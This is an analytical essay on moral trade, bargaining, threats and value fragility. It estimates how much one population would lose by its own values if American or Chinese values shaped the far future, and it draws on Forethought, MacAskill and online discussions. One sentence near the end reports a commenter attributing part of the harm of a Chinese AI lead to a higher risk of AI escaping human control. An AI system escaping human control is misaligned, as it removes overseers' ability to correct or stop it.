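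An equal split is no better than a gamble here. If the two populations tossed a coin for everything, each would have an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.05, which also averages 0.525. The split is better only if the alternative is a fight that would destroy some of what they are fighting over. In the Milky Way example, a coin toss would give each population about 0.5 on average, while the trade gives both nearly 1.

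Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that this kind of reasoning treats the total as fixed. One civilization might specialize in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Both would benefit from working together, because more galaxies move out of reach with every year of delay. This is a good reason to cooperate, but it does little to resolve the disagreement. If cooperation brought 10 percent more galaxies within reach, A would still control only half of them and regard the other half as nearly wasted.

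### Goods that serve two value systems

A and B could do better than splitting the galaxies if a single use of a galaxy suited them both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each population scores a galaxy of such beings at 0.9, filling every galaxy with them would give each population 0.9 instead of 0.525. The hybrid is better than the split for both populations only if each scores it above 0.525.

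Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that when two parties have linear values, a perfect hybrid of their ideals can at most double what they would get by keeping their own halves. Even that gain may be hard to achieve if each population's ideal is very specific. For example, a brain designed to produce the most bliss per gram may have no room for the wisdom that the other population values.

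In the same essay, bargaining looks more promising for goods that everybody values a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with simulated copies of themselves, and cares almost nothing for copies of anyone else. They all also value civilizations of happy, flourishing people, but only a thousandth as much as their own copies. Without a bargain, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing civilizations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold improvement.

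If *N* people own equal shares, they all benefit from switching to a shared good when each values it more than 1/*N* as much as their favorite use. Two governments that each controlled half the galaxies would have to value it more than half as much, while a billion citizens with equal shares would only have to value it more than a billionth as much. This is a reason to think shared human values could matter a great deal even if most people put something else first.

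The deal improves each person's score a thousandfold, but only from a millionth to a thousandth, on a scale where 1 means having copies of oneself everywhere. An outsider who never cared about the copies might rate the result much higher.

The deal is also hard to enforce, because each person would prefer everybody else to switch while they went on making copies. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs will fail if one person refuses. If only 90 percent have to sign, people may hope that enough others will sign without them. Forethought therefore prefers governments that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for. Even with enforcement, some people might not want to switch. Donors today seldom give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar, which suggests that many people set aside a fixed share of their money for giving, regardless of how much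 it achieves.

### Why similar populations may have less to trade

People with similar values can gain less from trade than people with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could agree on a shrine in a forest, but Annie and Bob can't agree on a ceremony because each wants it to honor only their own god.

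Americans and Chinese share most of their priorities, and similar populations may gain little from a deal because they would lose little without one. In the earlier example with three goods, A cares most about knowledge and B about friendship. If value is a product, A loses less than 5 percent when B decides alone, so a deal can recover little. If value is linear, an equal split lets A spend its half on knowledge and B spend its half on friendship. That cuts A's loss from 40 percent to 20 percent and leaves B with a loss of about 6 percent, and neither can do better without making the other worse off.

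Two populations that each put their own nation first are similar in the way Annie and Bob are, which is the kind of similarity to worry about. Forethought considers a nationalist who values national benefit 100 times as much as a good that everyone shares. This person would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Bargaining could then make each nation better at pursuing its own project without reconciling the two.

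### How bargaining can fail

A population needs something to bargain with. If B owns everything from the start, the default is B's ideal future, and A gets only what B chooses to give. Whether B gives anything depends heavily on what A wants. If A wants only the Milky Way, B would give it up as long as B put a weight of more than about one 20-billionth on A's satisfaction. If both populations have linear values and want every galaxy, B would give A nothing unless B cared more about A's satisfaction than its own. Forethought adds that when few people hold power, many moral views have nobody to bargain for them.

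Majority rule can also prevent good deals. MacAskill points out that most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value highly but a minority does. Similarly, suppose A has 60 percent of the votes and bans the copying of minds because most of its people find it distasteful, while people in B consider it the best thing a civilization could do. B would have given up a great deal for an exemption, and A might have preferred what B would have offered to the ban. Goldstein and Salib reply that rights can protect minorities and that legislatures can work out compromises. Ord gives the example of a senator with the deciding vote who supports several of the government's bills in return for the one policy the senator cares about most.

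Bargaining may also come too late, since someone who has already turned a wilderness into computers can't sell it back to the people who wanted it wild. Goldstein and Salib are less worried about people who claim resources early, because owners can sell to whoever values the resources more. They note that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, despite their enormous early advantages. This is reassuring about owners who want money, but an owner with linear values who wants the galaxies for their own project has no reason to sell.

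Bargaining early is risky because values may change after the deal. Forethought points out that people who would be content with modest goods today may want ever more once they are very rich. In the Milky Way example, A sells nearly every galaxy because it has no use for them. If A's descendants reflect and adopt the total view, they will own about one 20-billionth of what they want, and will probably think the deal was a mistake. On the other hand, MacAskill suggests that people who don't yet know what they would want after reflection may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure.

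Both sides also need to trust each other, which Ord divides into two problems. Victoria has to know that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would largely solve the first problem. The second is harder, since no contract can establish what somebody would have done without it. B might falsely claim that it was about to settle a nebula that A values, to get something from A in return for leaving it alone.

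Bargaining depends on people being willing to trade their principles, and they may not be. For *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asked about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election whether they would agree to deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, in which people on opposite sides redirect their political donations to a neutral cause. Large majorities were open to it, though fewer for abortion than for party politics. People with stronger views were less willing. The most common practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word, followed by discomfort with treating beliefs as something to sell. When Pelc tried to make such deals seem normal by mentioning that legislators trade votes, people became less willing. The results are encouraging for deals between ordinary Americans over small sums, but they are not evidence about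 Chinese respondents or the committed minorities who might care most about distant galaxies.

### Threats to create what the other side hates

If one side makes threats instead of offering something the other wants, the other can end up worse off than if they had never met. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a large number of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Threats are more believable from people who want to carry them out anyway, such as the respondents in the eternal-punishment survey who would create a hell.

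MacAskill shows how much damage a few threats could do if carried out. Suppose 1 percent of all resources goes into creating the worst things possible by somebody's standards, and the rest into creating the best. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bad things count 100 times as much, it scores 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

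Threats that are carried out can outweigh the gains from bargaining. In the earlier example, a hybrid good raised each population's score from 0.525 to 0.9. Suppose that bargaining also leads to threats, and 1 percent of resources is used to carry them out against A. A's score is then 0.891 minus 0.01 times the weight it gives to bad things. If that weight is more than about 37, A would have done better with a simple split and no further dealings with B. MacAskill roughly estimates, allowing for uncertainty about morality, that bad things should count 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. At a weight of 10, carrying out threats with about 3.4 percent of resources would cancel the gain. The danger is therefore greatest for people who care far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and for those who count goods and bads separately.

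Laws already forbid many threats, but MacAskill doubts that it is easy to say which ones they should forbid. Threatening to break someone's legs is a crime, but asking for money because you will be sad without it isn't, even if your sadness would distress the other person. A and B would have to agree on where to draw the line between a threat and a hard bargain, and the side that is better at making threats might not want a line.

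### If one population's values prevail alone

Bargaining matters most to the side that would otherwise lose. The table compares A's scores in the examples so far, leaving out threats.

| What the populations want | B decides alone | Coin toss for control | Deal from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wants only the Milky Way, B wants every galaxy | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both want every galaxy, and each values the other's use at 5% | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
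| The same, with a hybrid that both score at 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.9 |
| Same three goods, different top priority, linear values | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first row, which population is ahead hardly matters if the two make a deal, but the value depends entirely on it if they don't. In the second, A loses nearly half the value even with a deal. In the last, A keeps most of the value even if B ignores A completely.

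However, people in B disagree with one another and could trade among themselves, so B's values needn't prevail as a single block. In surveys, the two populations overlap a lot, so many of the values held in A also have supporters in B. If even a small minority in B wanted the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia, it could get the galaxy by trading with others in B who cared only about the total.

Dividing the galaxies helps even when everyone has linear values. Suppose 55 percent of people in A and 45 percent in B want one use of the galaxies, everybody else wants another, and each group values the other's use at 5 percent of its own. If the citizens of the leading country all get equal shares, the future is worth about 0.57 to the first group when A leads and 0.48 when B leads, where 1 means that all the galaxies go to the use it prefers. If the majority in the leading country decides everything,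 those values become 1 and 0.05, so which country leads matters ten times as much to that group.

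## A worked estimate for American and Chinese values

Nobody knows how much Americans would lose, by their own values, in a future shaped by Chinese values, but even a rough calculation can show what the answer depends on. The numbers here are illustrative guesses. We call Americans population A and Chinese people population B. We assume for now that B decides alone, without reflecting or bargaining, and we judge the result by A's values.

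### Three possibilities and their average

Somebody who has followed the arguments might think there is a 60 percent chance that both populations care about the same goods in different proportions, with diminishing returns. A lost 4.6 percent in the example of this with knowledge, friendship and nature. They might give a 30 percent chance to linear values with the same favorite use for a galaxy, in which case A loses nothing. The remaining 10 percent is for linear values with different favorites, in which case A loses 95 percent if it considers B's favorite only 5 percent as good as its own.

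| What the two populations' values are like | Probability | A's loss | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, different proportions | 60% | 4.6% | 2.8 points |
| Linear, same favorite | 30% | 0% | 0 points |
| Linear, different favorites | 10% | 95% | 9.5 points |
| All three | 100% | | 12.3 points |

The expected loss is about 12 percent, so A should accept an extinction risk of up to 12 percent to get its own future instead of B's. A has a 90 percent chance of losing less than 5 percent of the future's value and a 10 percent chance of losing nearly all of it. The near-total loss is the least likely possibility, but it accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected loss.

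The 10 percent is close to a pure guess, because the large surveys have no question about how people would most like to use a galaxy's resources, and few people would have an answer ready.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the probability of different favorites changes, the other two possibilities split the remaining probability in the same ratio as before.

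| Change to the estimate | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Different proportions cost A 9.2% instead of 4.6% | 15% |
| Diminishing returns get 30% and a shared linear favorite gets 60% | 11% |
| A considers B's favorite half as good as its own | 8% |
| Different favorites get 1% | 4% |
| Different favorites get 30% | 31% |

Doubling the loss from different proportions adds less than 3 percentage points to the estimate. Each additional percentage point of probability assigned to different favorites adds about 0.9 points, so two people who disagree only about that probability could reach estimates of 4 percent and 31 percent.

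The estimate also leaves out the possibility that B's future lacks something A considers indispensable, for example because B fills it with simulated people who A thinks aren't conscious. If 5 percentage points of probability move from the different-proportions case to a total loss of this kind, the expected loss rises to 17 percent.

The 60 percent for diminishing returns may be too high as well, because people who are easily satisfied today might behave differently once they are extremely rich. Forethought expects them to spend more and more on whatever they tire of most slowly. Suppose somebody's satisfaction is

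100√x + y

where *x* is what they spend on their own life and *y* is what they spend on a cause. They do best to spend the first 2,500 units on themselves, because until then each extra unit adds more than 1 to the total, and to spend everything after that on the cause. With 1,000 units they spend nothing on the cause, and a researcher could reasonably conclude that they don't care about it. With a million units they spend 99.75 percent on it.

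The cause needn't be generous. Forethought mentions people who might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Weak evidence also suggests that wealth doesn't make people much more altruistic. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn them $800 billion a year, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those potential earnings.

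Reflection could change both the chance that values are linear and the chance that linear values have different favorites. The original estimate put these at 40 percent and 25 percent. The expected loss varies a lot with both:

| Chance that values are linear | Favorites differ 5% of the time | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 40% | 5% | 12% | 31% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 58% |

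If reflection nearly always leads both populations to the same favorite, whether their values are linear makes little difference. But Forethought suspects that shared human feelings aren't enough to single out one experience from the vast number possible. If so, the right-hand column is more realistic.

But most of the loss in that column would have little to do with nationality. Suppose that after reflection two Americans would have different favorites 70 percent of the time, and an American and a Chinese person 75 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance of linear values, a typical American expects to lose 58 percent if a randomly chosen Chinese person's values shape the future, and at least 53 percent if a randomly chosen American's do. Less than 5 percentage points of the loss come from the difference between the countries.

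Bargaining makes the most difference when the two populations have different favorites. If they start with equal shares and each uses its own half, the original expected loss of 12 percent falls to 7.5 percent. If they also find a hybrid use that both score at 0.9, the loss falls to 3.8 percent. Threats could reverse the gain. Suppose 1 percent of resources goes to carrying out threats against A, and A counts bad things 100 times as heavily as good ones. The expected loss is then 14 percent even with the hybrid, nearly twice the loss when each population uses its own half. If B owns everything from the start and doesn't care what A wants, the loss stays at 12 percent.

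### A third party's yardstick

If somebody from Nigeria scores both futures by her own values, the difference between her two scores depends on how fragile value is. More fragility doesn't always make the difference bigger.

| How fragile value is | One population's future | The other's future | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| In between | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Very fragile | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

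Which population leads matters much to her only if value is moderately fragile. If value is robust, both populations make a future she likes, and if it is very fragile, both miss what she cares about.

A simple model gives the same pattern. Suppose one population's values are twice as far from hers as the other's, and each step away from her values multiplies the score by the same fraction. If the nearer population's future scores *x*, the farther one's scores *x*². The difference, *x* − *x*², is 0.03 when *x* is 0.97 and 0.02 when *x* is 0.02. It is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when *x* is one-half. (If one population is more than twice as far away, the difference can be larger in the middle, but it still shrinks toward zero at both ends.)

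One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, a 2025 LessWrong discussion, described people who mainly worried that optimizing for Chinese values would produce a worse future. Strong fragility seems to support this worry, but for a Nigerian it applies equally to American values, which aren't hers either. She would need separate evidence that one country's values are closer to her own, and the more fragile value is, the less that closeness helps. An American who disagrees with most other Americans is in much the same position.

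A future that scores 0.02 is still twice as good as one that scores 0.01, so she should accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to get the better one. The difference between them is only 0.01, and she would accept the risk only because she has so little to lose. Getting 2 percent of the resources for people who share her values would add about 0.02, twice as much as switching from the worse population to the better one.

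These estimates assume that a future that doesn't match her values scores close to 0. This is plausible for a random arrangement of matter, but people who deliberately create suffering could push the score far below 0. Suppose that value is very fragile, and that eternal punishment takes up 0.5 percent of the resources in the better future and 0.7 percent in the worse one. If she considers resources spent on punishment 100 times as bad as the same resources put to their best use would be good, the scores fall from 0.02 and 0.01 to −0.48 and −0.69. The difference grows from 0.01 to 0.21, and she considers both futures worse than extinction.

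So when very bad outcomes are possible, strong fragility no longer guarantees that the difference is small. Which country would be better still depends on which would create more suffering. The survey on eternal punishment found a gap between Chinese and American respondents that could easily be due to chance. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which reports that survey, defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means. It attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and governments, and less than 3 percent to democracies.

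These figures are a good reason to fear fanatics in power, but they are weak evidence about the values of whole populations. The same work compares North and South Korea, which had been one people before they separated in the mid-twentieth century. Because they have had different governments, South Koreans are now more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans and far freer, while the North runs a network of political prison camps.

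### What people have concluded

In October 2025, OscarD, who isn't American, asked whether supporting the United States over China in AI was just selfish, and explored the question in *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. OscarD tentatively expects people to live fairly well in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and a superintelligent AI might be able to plan an economy without disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But OscarD expects such a future to miss most of the possible value, because one or a few leaders would hold power and people would find it hard to get new moral ideas heard.

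Most of this argument would disappear if both governments did what their citizens wanted. The main remaining claims about values are that the West has produced most of the moral innovation of recent centuries, and that Western countries seem more likely to extend their concern to animals. The commenter Joseph Chu pointed out that Mohism, an ancient Chinese philosophy that emphasizes equality and the greatest good, closely resembles utilitarianism and is far older. Chu expected a Chinese-led future to be notably different but wasn't sure it would be much worse. In another comment on *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a reader objected that the essay treats the values of today's Chinese leaders as permanent, although the leadership's worldview has changed massively several times in the past century.

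Wei Dai's remark about eternal punishment had prompted the researcher's reply about the survey. Wei Dai was "pretty torn" but leaned slightly the other way, partly because Western subcultures might break away after AI transforms the economy and found space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. OscarD values pluralism because it lets new moral ideas develop, while Wei Dai fears what some people in a plural society would do with their freedom. People who care mainly about finding the best possible use of a galaxy have reason to side with OscarD, but Wei Dai's worry is more serious for those who think a single colony of torture could spoil everything else.

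When Tomás B. asked why anyone should assume that American AGI would be better, the answers were also mixed. One commenter argued that people vary more within countries than between them, and noted that the AI company most committed to free software had turned out to be Chinese. But the same commenter thought that 100 random Americans writing a constitution for an AI would probably put more weight on self-determination, and less on unity, than 100 random Chinese people would. Another replied that the constitution's writers won't be a random sample of their country, whether they are Google's staff or a government's security agencies. This matters for any forecast, but it concerns who holds power rather than how much the populations differ.

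Another commenter thought that superintelligence would make the differences between human political systems trivial, because neither the Communist Manifesto nor the Federalist Papers were written with anything so powerful in mind. The same commenter suspected that culture and individual psychology might matter more than politics. The differences between political systems may become trivial, but if the AI does what people want, its power makes their wishes more important.

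One commenter had the impression that Americans consider their values right for everybody, while a Chinese AI might consider Chinese values right for China and leave other countries alone. If so, China would resemble the population that wants only the Milky Way, which is easy to make a deal with, and America would resemble the one that wants every galaxy. The comment offers no data, and the two attitudes could easily be reversed. But it is worth measuring whether a population wants its values to prevail everywhere, which is different from how strongly people hold those values.

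One participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* attributed perhaps two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese victory to a higher risk that AI would escape human control, and three-fifths to a worse far future if it didn't. The three-fifths would include the effects of government as well as values. Another participant had heard the same people cite loss of control in one setting and a worse far future in another, and suspected that they chose whichever reason would persuade the listener.

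A more recent LessWrong post, *China won't win the AI race* (June 2026), compares the two states' willingness to slow AI development, their use of AI in war and surveillance, and how they share wealth. Its author had started with the usual assumption that an American victory would be better, but came to believe that a Chinese one "wouldn't be much worse". As a citizen of an American ally, the author still slightly preferred the United States, but could see why many other people wouldn't. The post gives no number for the difference, and its evidence is about the conduct of governments and companies.

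William MacAskill has estimated a related quantity, the share of its potential value that humanity would achieve on average if it survived. In *What We Owe The Future*, he put it below 1 percent. According to Forethought, he raised his estimate to close to 10 percent because of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after further analysis.

This limits how large the difference between the countries could be, but doesn't estimate it. Suppose the two countries have equal chances of leading, and neither future is worse than extinction. If the average score is 0.075, the two scores add up to 0.15 and can't differ by more than that. A loss of about 12 percent would mean a much smaller difference, such as 0.080 against 0.070.

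Forethought also makes a rough guess that shows how a larger difference could arise. If 1% of people have altruistic preferences, they might make up about 10% of those with roughly linear preferences. After trade, people with linear preferences would own nearly all the distant galaxies. Suppose for simplicity that the altruists all agree with one another, hold a tenth of those galaxies, and consider everybody else's use of the rest worthless. By their standards, a future led by a country where 1% of people are altruists scores 0.10, and a future led by a country where 0.5% are altruists scores 0.05. A survey of 1,000 people in each country would find about ten altruists in one and five in the other. That gap could easily happen by chance, so the survey would be too small to detect a difference that halves the value of the future by the altruists' standards.

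### Common mistakes

Effect size and overlap don't measure how much of the future's value a country would lose, so an effect size of 0.5 doesn't imply a loss of half, and an overlap of 80 percent doesn't imply a loss of 20 percent. In the tradition example, the averages were 5 and 6 and the standard deviation was 2, which gave an effect size of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the effect size would have been 1, but the averages would still have been one point apart. If each country's policy follows its average, A's average citizen loses exactly the same amount in both cases. A country can even lose all of the future's value when the two populations' ratings are identical, if their values have different shapes.

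Another mistake is to treat differences in circumstances as differences in ends. OscarD cites a ranking of 24 countries in which China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of its economy, compared with 1.44 percent in the United States. It would be easy to conclude that Americans care nearly 50 times as much about strangers. But when Chu asked Chinese people to donate to a malaria charity, they usually answered that this was the local government's responsibility. Chu adds that scandals involving the Red Cross have made people in China wary of donating. Someone who thinks the government should help the poor may care about them just as much as someone who writes a check. (OscarD puts little weight on the ranking for similar reasons.)

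The same mistake can make either country look better. One person who answered Tomás B. claimed that China had practically no concept of animal welfare. Another replied that 14 percent of Chinese people are vegetarian, compared with about 4 percent of Americans, and that people in China eat less meat on average. Someone then responded that the true figure for China seemed to be nearer 5 percent, and that people there might eat less meat because they are poorer.

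A third commenter cited a study in which Christian Welzel compared support for "emancipative values" in 87 countries. Japan ranked above the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West was no longer statistically significant after Welzel controlled for education and access to knowledge. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that part of the present gap could close as countries develop, since values may also affect how quickly a country develops.

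People also often treat their own values as neutral. In the same discussion, one person wrote that Western AI would be more likely to give weight to humanity's values, and another replied that this sounded like preferring Western AI because it would have Western values. OscarD is more open about the standard used in the essay, and counts it in the West's favor that utilitarianism and effective altruism, OscarD's own views, are more common there. A reader who rejects those views could accept every fact in the essay and still reach the opposite conclusion.

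Swapping the countries is one way to notice this mistake. A Chinese reader who used the same probabilities and losses would expect to lose about 12 percent in a future shaped by American values. Both could be right by their own standards, but neither calculation would give the Nigerian a reason to prefer one country to the other.
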